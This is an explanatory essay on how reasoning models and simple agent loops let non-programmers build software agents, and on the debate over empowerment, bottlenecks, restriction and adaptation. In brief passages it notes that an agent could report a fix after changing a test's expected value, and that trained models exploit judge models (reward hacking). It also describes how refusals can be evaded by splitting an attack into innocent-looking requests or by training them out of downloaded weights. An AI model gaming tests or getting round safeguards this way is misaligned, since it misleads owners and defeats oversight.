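# How Widely Available Reasoning Models Change Who Can Build Software Agents, and What That Means for Safety

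## What a software agent is and what reasoning models changed

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by operating a computer. It runs commands, edits files, opens web pages, and chooses each step based on the results of the last. It relies on a language model, which companies train on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. Most agents now use reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering or acting. Anyone can rent such a model over the internet or, with suitable hardware, download one. As a result, people with no engineering training now build software, including agents, by describing what they want in ordinary language.

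The change matters for safety because agents take actions that someone has to answer for. An engineer can read the code an agent has written and spot a bad command, but someone who can't read code has to judge the work by its visible results. Someone who means harm can also get work done that once required a skilled accomplice.

The word "agent" was vague for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes gathering 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on this one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

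### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a programmer connects it to an ordinary program called a scaffold, or harness, which gives the model tools, returns their results and controls when the process stops. A tool is any action the scaffold can carry out at the model's request, such as searching the web or running a command in the shell, the text interface programmers use to operate a computer.

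Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's goal. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format for one particular action. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no tool call. In outline:

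```
history = [instructions, list of tools, goal]
repeat up to 200 times:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply has no tool call:
        show reply to the user
        stop
    result = carry out the tool call
    add result to history
tell the user: out of steps
```

Suppose the goal is "fix the failing test in this project". A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the correct one. On the first pass, the model requests a command that runs all the tests, and the scaffold returns the output, which shows that a 10% discount on an order of 100 should give 90 but the code gave 110. On the second pass, the model requests the file that computes discounts. On the third, it requests an edit that changes a plus sign to a minus sign. On the fourth, it requests another test run, and all the tests pass. On the fifth, the model writes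 that it has fixed the bug, and the loop stops because that reply contains no tool call.

The model's own output ends the loop, so "finished" means only that its last output contained no further actions. The model could also have reached the same closing message by changing the test's expected value to 110. An owner who read only that message would miss the change, though a programmer who looked at the edit would quickly catch it.

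The record is also the agent's working memory, and its size is limited by the context window. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. Bolin explains that Codex then compacts the record by replacing it with a shorter version that represents what has happened so far. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, points out that if compaction keeps only what is relevant to the task, it can drop a safety constraint that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it.

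A software agent doesn't take much code. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues build a working one in about 60 lines. If a command fails or runs too long, their scaffold passes the error message to the model, which can then try something else. The same team's small public agent, described on mini-swe-agent's *Nano SWE Agent* page, has a core of about 100 lines and no tool except the shell. It scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. In 2024 the team had put most of its effort into special tools and interfaces for its agent, but a year later it found much of that unnecessary because the models had become more capable. The score comes from the agent's makers, and a benchmark with a clear bug and a definite test is easier than most real work. Still, it is good evidence that the progress came from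 better models rather than a more complex loop.

### Why the first agents failed

Programmers were already putting models in loops in 2023, with poor results. The usual explanation is compounding error. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, steps fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent can lower its effective error rate by correcting its mistakes. If it errs on 2% of steps but notices and fixes half of those errors, its effective error rate is 1%. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any actual agent.

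| Agent (illustrative) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% reliable per step | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 98% reliable, repairs half its errors | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% reliable per step | 95% | 78% | 37% |

Small gains on each step add up to large gains over a long task, which is why agents could seem useless for a while and then become useful fairly suddenly.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. The model also predicts that the task length an agent can manage with 80% success is about a third of its half-life. The evaluation group METR, whose data Ord used, had measured a wider gap than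 this model predicts. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the task lengths for 80% success are four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

Ord has since changed his mind, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his revised view that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk falls as a task goes on. The same paper questions whether the data can show even this. Tasks differ in difficulty, and if agents fail the hard ones early, the runs still going will look safer with time even though no single task became safer. *The Horizon Gap* treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. The alternative it describes is still risky for an owner who leaves an agent unsupervised, since it expects runs to go either fine or badly wrong, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

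Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment that gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once the record contained their earlier ones. Larger models showed this effect just as smaller ones did, but letting the model think before each answer reduced it.

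METR found a similar pattern when its researchers read transcripts of 31 failed runs by an agent using a 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and 32 runs by newer agents. The newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than the older one, which tended to repeat the action that had just failed. But the newer agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, or when they had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to.

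### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, with roughly the same amount of computation for each. If it must answer immediately, it does about as much computation for a hard question as for an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", lets it do more computation before it answers. Researchers first got models to do this by asking in the prompt, or by training them on worked solutions written by people. Such solutions are expensive to produce and limit the model to human ways of solving problems.

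OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its model o1, reported a different route, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose both with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking when answering. The second result was new in practice, and it meant that a user could get a better answer from the same model by paying for more computation.

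OpenAI said little about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in detail, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, set it out step by step. They began with an ordinary language model and a stock of questions whose answers a machine can check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program scored them: for mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems a compiler and a set of test cases did the job. Training then compared each attempt with the other 15 through a quantity called the advantage:

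*advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group*

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the model more likely to produce the text of the right attempts and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones, with limits on how much one update can change the model. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

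Nobody graded the reasoning itself, yet over 10,400 training steps the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew to include up to thousands of tokens of reasoning. It began to check its results and drop unproductive approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning. In an agent, this habit of checking its work serves the function described in the middle row of the table above. When a test fails and the output is added to the record, a model trained into a tendency to doubt its last step is more likely to go back and fix it.

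Code suits this training unusually well because a test suite can check programs thousands of times, in seconds or minutes each, without a human grader. Essays have no equivalent test. Developers can train a second model to act as a judge, but Guo and colleagues avoided this for reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking. After training, a coding agent can also check its work with the same kind of tests that determined its reward.

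A test checks only what someone thought to test. A shopping site can pass every test its owner cares about and still show one customer's address to another. Training on tests rewards software that passes them, so it rewards security only if someone has written tests for it.

DeepSeek's model was still limited as an agent. It could not use tools, and the company had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking a change to a large program takes a long time. Guo and colleagues reported that the model did excellently in programming contests but was not much better at software engineering than the model they had started from. Closing that gap took training aimed at the work agents do. The cloud version of Codex, which OpenAI launched in May 2025, ran on a reasoning model tuned for software engineering. Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that OpenAI later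 kept separate general and Codex variants of GPT-5.3.

### From autocomplete to autonomous agents

The first widely used coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022 and suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. ChatGPT followed in November, and programmers began copying code from its chat window. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists tried to eliminate the copying. AutoGPT, the best known of their projects, ran GPT-4 in a loop to work toward a goal. It drew a great deal of attention but seldom finished anything difficult.

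OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) together with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and alter a reasoning model. On 2 February Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the term "vibe coding" for a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He described what he wanted, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted error messages back in until the errors went away. He thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. The term spread far beyond such projects, and Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025.

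Coding agents arrived over the same months. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes agents that work beside a developer who watches and approves each change from agents that take a task away and return finished work. The first kind spread from early 2025, and GitHub launched one of the second kind on 19 May 2025. The distinction has since blurred, because Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, and users now largely choose how closely to watch. Meanwhile, companies such as Replit and Lovable sold app-building tools aimed mainly at people who don't program.

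As of December 2026, the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for making agents do only what their users intended are still imperfect.

### Three kinds of builder

"Building with agents" covers three activities, and they call for different knowledge and go wrong in different ways.

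A program maker uses a coding agent to produce software, such as a booking page for a hair salon. The finished product is ordinary code, and the agent has no further role in it. The danger is that the code may contain flaws its owner can't see.

An agent operator configures an existing agent and gives it tasks. For example, an operator might connect OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to an email account and tell it to deal with the invoices. Operators may never write code, but they decide which accounts and files the agent can reach. The agent may take a harmful action, such as deleting a folder or paying the wrong person.

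An agent developer writes the scaffold or trains the model. Writing a basic scaffold now takes little time. Developer Ivan Leo, quoted in an O'Reilly article, estimates 30 minutes for an agent that can edit code. According to the article, search, email and database agents follow the same pattern. Training a capable reasoning model from scratch still requires a well-funded laboratory, but modifying a published one takes far fewer resources.

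One person can be all three in an afternoon. A shop owner can ask a coding agent to write an agent that answers customers, then switch it on without reading any of the code. In the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues, the agent passes whatever command the model writes straight to the computer's shell, and the only restraint is a 30-second time limit. The tutorial also explains how to confine those commands to an isolated environment, which is a small change for someone who knows to ask for it.

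## Four views of what wide access does

Few people dispute that software agents now do useful work, or that someone who can't program can run one, but they disagree about what follows. On the empowerment view, people who understand a problem will build their own tools for it, mostly to everyone's benefit. On the bottleneck view, code has become easy to produce, but judgement, review and adoption are as scarce as before, so the effects will arrive slowly. On the restriction view, the means of harm spread faster than protections do, so developers and governments should withhold some capabilities and some degrees of autonomy. On the adaptation view, capabilities will spread whatever anyone does, so society should use the time before they do to build defences. Many writers hold two of these views at once.

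### Empowerment

In his April 2025 essay *Power to the people*, Karpathy writes that electricity, computers, GPS and the internet reached governments and companies before individuals, because new technology tends to be scarce, costly and hard to use. He argues that language models reversed this pattern, and that ordinary people were the first to get the most out of them.

Karpathy argues that a model is passably good at many things but fully reliable at none. An organisation already employs lawyers, analysts and engineers, so a model makes it a bit better at what it could already do. One person is an expert in one field at most, so the same model lets that person do things they couldn't do before. Organisations are also slowed down by old systems they have to connect, regulations they have to follow and much less room for error. By the end of 2025, Karpathy was describing programming as something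 anyone can do.

The case for software in particular also depends on who has the useful knowledge. Before agents, a person with a problem had to explain it to a programmer, who had to learn enough about the field to write the program. Many small tools weren't worth that trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell an agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and can spot the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The paper counts this person as an expert at the task. It concludes from usage records that success depends much more on how well people understand the problem than on whether they trained as programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) makes the related claim that agents make it easier for workers to take on technical tasks close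 to their own jobs that used to need a specialist.

If that is right, wide access will produce much useful software that nobody would have paid a programmer to write. Both companies sell coding agents, though, and Anthropic's researchers could see only whether a session appeared to end well, not whether anyone later used the result.

Supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also argue that these models give users more control. The company behind a hosted model can change it, withdraw it or refuse a customer, but nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt much of the empowerment view, yet they too favour open releases. They warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if most applications rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes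 them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also point out that when only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access safety research needs. They admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend such releases only cautiously.

Karpathy claimed that individuals gain more from AI than organisations do, but said he would change his mind if money could buy much better AI. In early 2025, he wrote that Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. That was already becoming less true, since reasoning models let users pay for better answers. Agents have widened the gap, because a user can run many at once. By June 2026, the heaviest users of Codex inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Karpathy's claim now looks much weaker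 than when he made it, though a cheap agent may still be a huge gain for someone who had no programmer before.

Understanding a problem is also different from understanding the software that solves it. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, recalls building MenuGen, an app that turned a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. His coding agent tried to match payments to customer accounts by email address, which fails when a customer pays with one address and logs in with another. Someone had to insist on a permanent ID for each user, and that required knowledge of software, not food. Karpathy now separates vibe coding from "agentic engineering", the professional skill of directing agents without losing correctness or security.

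The empowerment view would be hard to defend if people who know their field but can't program mostly ended up with tools that they abandoned, or that harmed their customers in ways the builders never noticed.

### The bottleneck

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Their main precedent is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Their safety example is a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs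 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in practice the tool relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Mistakes like that are hard to find in advance, so hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the argument to coding agents. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering something that a person has checked and will answer for. Agents have shortened the execution, but the other two parts depend on people who understand the program, the business and its customers.

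How much this matters depends on how much of the work was coding to begin with. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it, depending on the study. If agents made coding instant and left everything else unchanged, output would rise by this factor:

*maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent coding)*

If coding takes up 9% of working time, cutting that to zero would raise output by about 10%. If it takes up 61%, output would rise to about 2.6 times its current level. These are upper limits however good agents become at writing code, because coding time can't fall below zero.

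Economists call a related idea the weak-link hypothesis. When the steps of a production process can't replace one another, speeding up one mainly creates a queue at the next. Demirer and colleagues use it to explain why agents increased how much code developers wrote far more than how many programs they released. The programmer Armin Ronacher thinks reviewing pull requests, the bundles of changes that people submit to a project, is clearly becoming the bottleneck. One open-source project, Pi, now automatically closes pull requests unless they come from someone its maintainers trust.

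Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why better models wouldn't clear the queue. The first is that once an AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it equally well, so companies gain an advantage from higher-level decisions that people still make. This is a forecast, and it will be wrong if AI masters the higher-level decisions as fast as the lower-level ones. The second is that a society can use law and liability to require a person to be accountable for software, however capable the agents become. This reason is stronger, although it depends on a choice that people might not make. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the broader picture, particularly the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Agents could also plausibly become good enough at testing and review to shrink the delivery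 part as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that people outside the profession will take over making software. Programmers had the same hopes for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, which were each supposed to open programming to everyone. They argue that the real barrier was the need to make good decisions and remain accountable for them, rather than learning the syntax. They would bet against the change this time too, though they concede that the dispute may be partly about words.

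I'd put the disagreement with Karpathy more narrowly than either side's slogans suggest.

A person who makes a small tool for personal use already knows what it should do and answers to nobody else if it breaks, so the work of deciding and delivering almost disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are making many such tools, but they do not share Karpathy's optimism about software that other people depend on.

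The review bottleneck also slows only people who submit their work for review. A shop owner who publishes an app without review also publishes the errors a reviewer would have caught. Narayanan and Kapoor think stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised use in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in current knowledge. If such use turned out to be common and growing fast, the slow and orderly transition they expect would be much less plausible. It would also be less plausible if the amount of working, widely used software began to grow as fast as the amount of code.

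### Restriction

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner rejects the restriction view but presents its reasoning fairly and accepts most of it. Supporters argue that AI is improving at coding and scientific research, and that these abilities could at some point make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. Society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Supporters conclude that the only way to manage the danger is to stop the relevant models from spreading.

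The number of people with access matters a great deal in this argument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in ten million would attempt a catastrophic attack if able to. If 10,000 specialists have the skill, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.001. If a billion people have it, the expected number is 100, even though nobody has become more malicious. The calculation assumes that a model supplies everything the would-be attacker lacked, which for a biological weapon would include materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. The whole argument therefore depends on uplift, the difference that access to a model makes to what a person can do.

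Toner's example of the position comes from a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced AI chips to limit where they go. Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft and release. They would also build safeguards into models to make them less useful for attacks.

A separate argument concerns autonomy and applies even when the user isn't malicious. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues that risks to people increase as a user hands more control to an agent. Someone who approves each payment can stop a wrong one, but someone who has given an agent standing permission to pay invoices learns of the mistake afterwards. Approval also protects users less if they can't understand the agent's commands.

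In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a good objection to requiring a person to approve every action. They argue that the person will either approve actions without real scrutiny or lose out to a competitor with fewer checks. They prefer to limit what a system can reach, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when something crosses a set threshold. In practice, a ban on full autonomy would also restrict companies that sell agents much more than determined individuals, who can write an agent loop in a few dozen lines of code.

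Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar doubt about safeguards inside the model. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password can ask a model to summarise public profiles, and then to write a persuasive email. Each request looks like ordinary marketing, and only the attacker's own program combines them into an attack. Email filters and browser protections can catch the result regardless of who wrote it. This is a strong argument against relying on refusals alone, but a weaker one against having them, because they grant that safeguards create friction for casual attackers, the group that wide access would enlarge most.

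The other main objection is that limits on releases burden companies and their lawful users for harms that someone else would commit. Kapoor and Narayanan raise it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a government could stop at modest measures, because keeping a capability out of circulation would require controlling open-weight models, then hosted access to capable models, and perhaps the publication of research.

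Supporters of restriction would give this little weight if the danger were large enough and the controls worked. Their case would be much weaker if careful trials found that the models give little extra help to people who want to do harm. The same would be true if those people could download an equivalent model, because controls on hosted models would then mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules.

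### Adaptation and the adaptation window

Toner rejects indefinite restriction because matching a given level of AI performance gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it, even though training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive. She therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to limit who can train the most advanced models can watch a small number of enormous computing centres, but if it is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

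She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could track the few large stocks. Eventually anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. AI has developed in this way, unlike real nuclear technology.

A simple model shows how the time runs out. Let *C* be the cost of training a model with some dangerous ability when it first appears, *B* the budget of a group that wants one, and *k* the factor by which the cost falls each year. The group can afford to train its own after *t* years:

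*t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(k)*

Suppose the first model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls to a third each year. A group with $10 million then has to wait about 2.1 years, and a group with $1 million about 4.2 years. These figures are illustrative. The real wait could be much shorter, because a group doesn't need to train its own model if a developer publishes one with the same ability, a thief copies the weights, or a hosted model will do the work without refusing.

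The delay between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability is the adaptation window, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. During this window, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner's suggestions include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier argued that adaptation complements efforts to change what the models themselves can do.

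Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying wide release, which Toner supports for limited periods. Researchers can also help by forecasting a dangerous ability before it fully arrives, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. Defenders can then start preparing earlier, even if the date of wide availability stays the same.

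The argument rests on several assumptions, the first of which is that someone notices in time. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no window, because the models would have spread before anyone knew what they could do.

Defenders must also finish their repairs before attackers gain access to the same capabilities, and estimates of how long they have differ widely. Toner writes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. The two figures measure different things, since a model can be available to the public long before it fits on a laptop. The shorter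 figure is more relevant for an attacker who can rent computing power. A large technology company might well repair its software in a few months, but a school or a small hospital probably couldn't.

Wide access also gives defenders more to do. Any app that an untrained owner publishes may need repairs, and the owner may not know how to make them or even that something is wrong. A national programme to secure power stations and hospitals would miss most of these apps. Security improvements made during the window therefore have to outpace the new weaknesses that people add, and none of the writers who favour adaptation has shown that they would.

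Kapoor and Narayanan take encouragement from the history of computer security. Researchers have long had automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match. These tools were free to everyone, including attackers, and they became a normal part of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They say governments neglect defensive work because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together. The US federal government is bad at organising that, and giving orders to a handful of AI companies is comparatively easy. This is the most serious weakness in the adaptation view, and its own supporters have identified it. Even if adaptation is the best policy on paper, it may do badly without competent government.

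Toner is pessimistic if progress is so fast that several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, because the windows for adapting to them would overlap. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience with machines more capable than people.

### Which views fit together

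The empowerment and adaptation views are easy to combine. A person can welcome wide access, accept that attackers will have it too, and want the effort to go into defence. Open-weight models help with this, because a small organisation can use them to test its own systems. The two views are harder to reconcile during the window, when defenders benefit from having a capability that others don't. Project Glasswing is one way of handling this. Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts of this kind important but insufficient.

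The journalist Derek Thompson combines the bottleneck and restriction views. As Kapoor and Narayanan report his position, he agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. These claims are compatible because a hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator before the system does any good, while an attacker can skip all of that and may lose very little if an attempt fails. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt anything, but they combine the bottleneck view with adaptation rather than restriction.

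*Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes another combination, in which ordinary staff make the tools and experienced engineers decide what is safe to use. Large companies could work this way, but it offers less to a shop owner who has no engineer to ask.

Even the restriction and adaptation views are closer than they sound. When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to prepare, which is close to her own position. The remaining dispute is over whether a restriction should have an end date.

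The sharpest conflict is between lasting restriction and open-weight release. A developer who waits can still publish a model later but cannot undo its publication, which favours some delay when the danger is uncertain. But delay also withholds the model from people who would have used it well, including defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a society relying on restriction will be less prepared when the restriction fails.

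### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven factual questions.

1. What does a person still need in order to build an agent, and how far behind the best models are those that anyone can download? Low requirements support the empowerment view, while a short lag leaves little time for adaptation and makes lasting restriction harder.

2. Who is building with agents, and how well do they succeed? Anthropic's researchers expect knowledge of the problem to matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineering judgement to remain decisive for software that others rely on.

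3. Does more code become more working software that people use? If it does, review and adoption are weaker bottlenecks than Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

4. How secure is agent-built software when its owner can't check it? Widespread hidden flaws would turn some of the gains from wide access into costs for customers, and would leave defenders with more to repair.

5. What goes wrong when people run agents they can't supervise? Narayanan and Kapoor treat the worst accidents as rare lapses, whereas Mitchell and colleagues see risk as a consequence of handing over control.

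6. How much does wide access help attackers, compared with what they could do before and with what defenders gain? Large uplift for unskilled attackers would be the best evidence for restriction.

7. Which protections still work when anyone can run an agent? Refusals and account bans depend on a company standing between the user and the model. Limits on what an agent can reach depend on its owner setting them, and better defences at the target depend on someone paying for them.

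## What it now takes to build an agent

Anyone building an agent needs a capable model, a scaffold, tools with the credentials to use them, computing power and a way to check the results. In 2023 the model was the obstacle. By late 2026 a builder can rent or download a model that is good enough for many jobs. Most of the other parts come ready-made, but checking the results has changed least.

| Need | In 2023 | In late 2026 |
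|---|---|---|
| Capable model | GPT-4 on OpenAI's servers, too unreliable for long tasks | Several hosted models, with open-weight ones some months behind |
| Scaffold | Custom code to interpret replies and recover from errors | About 100 lines, or a finished product |
| Tools and credentials | A separate connector for each service | Shared connectors, and an owner who signs in and grants access |
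| Computing power | Rented with the model | Cents to a dollar or so per coding task, or a server for the largest open-weight models |
| Checking results | A person reads the code or tries the program | The agent runs tests, but someone must know what to test |

### Renting a model or downloading one

A builder who uses a hosted model pays by the token and has to accept the hosting company's rules. Downloading a model avoids that control and lets the builder try to train away its refusals, but the builder has to supply the hardware.

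For the largest models that is a serious obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The memory a model needs for its weights is simple to work out:

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes. A high-end gaming card holds about 32, so the weights alone would fill 44 cards. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only about 14 gigabytes at the same compression, so it fits on one card with room left for the conversation. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

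Many people avoid the hardware problem by renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Moonshot's own computers couldn't keep up with demand for Kimi K3, and the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations host and modify the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

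A company that rents out an open-weight model could still monitor or refuse a customer's requests. But if one company refuses a customer, another may accept them, and the model's original developer has no say in either decision.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag. They take the best open-weight model's score on some index of capability, find the date when a closed model first scored as high, and count the time since then:

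*lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the best open-weight score*

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models on 3 December 2026. The best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

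A lag of 93 days means people can now download models that perform as well as closed models did 93 days ago. It doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

A single day's figure depends a lot on which models were released that month, so Epoch AI averages over a longer period. From January to late May 2026, it found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. That rule is lenient, and requiring the open-weight model to have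 the higher score outright gives a lag of six months on the same data.

Epoch AI had earlier put open-source AI's average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a lag of 3.4 months in June 2026, down from a peak of almost ten months around the end of 2024.

The lag between closed and open-weight models tends to be longer on tests that are closer to real agent work or further from what developers train for. Cloutier and colleagues ran models on benchmarks of programming, research and office tasks, and found that Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2. Both were faster than in the previous generation, when an open-weight model needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning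 about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, since these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues have a similar reservation about their own results. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

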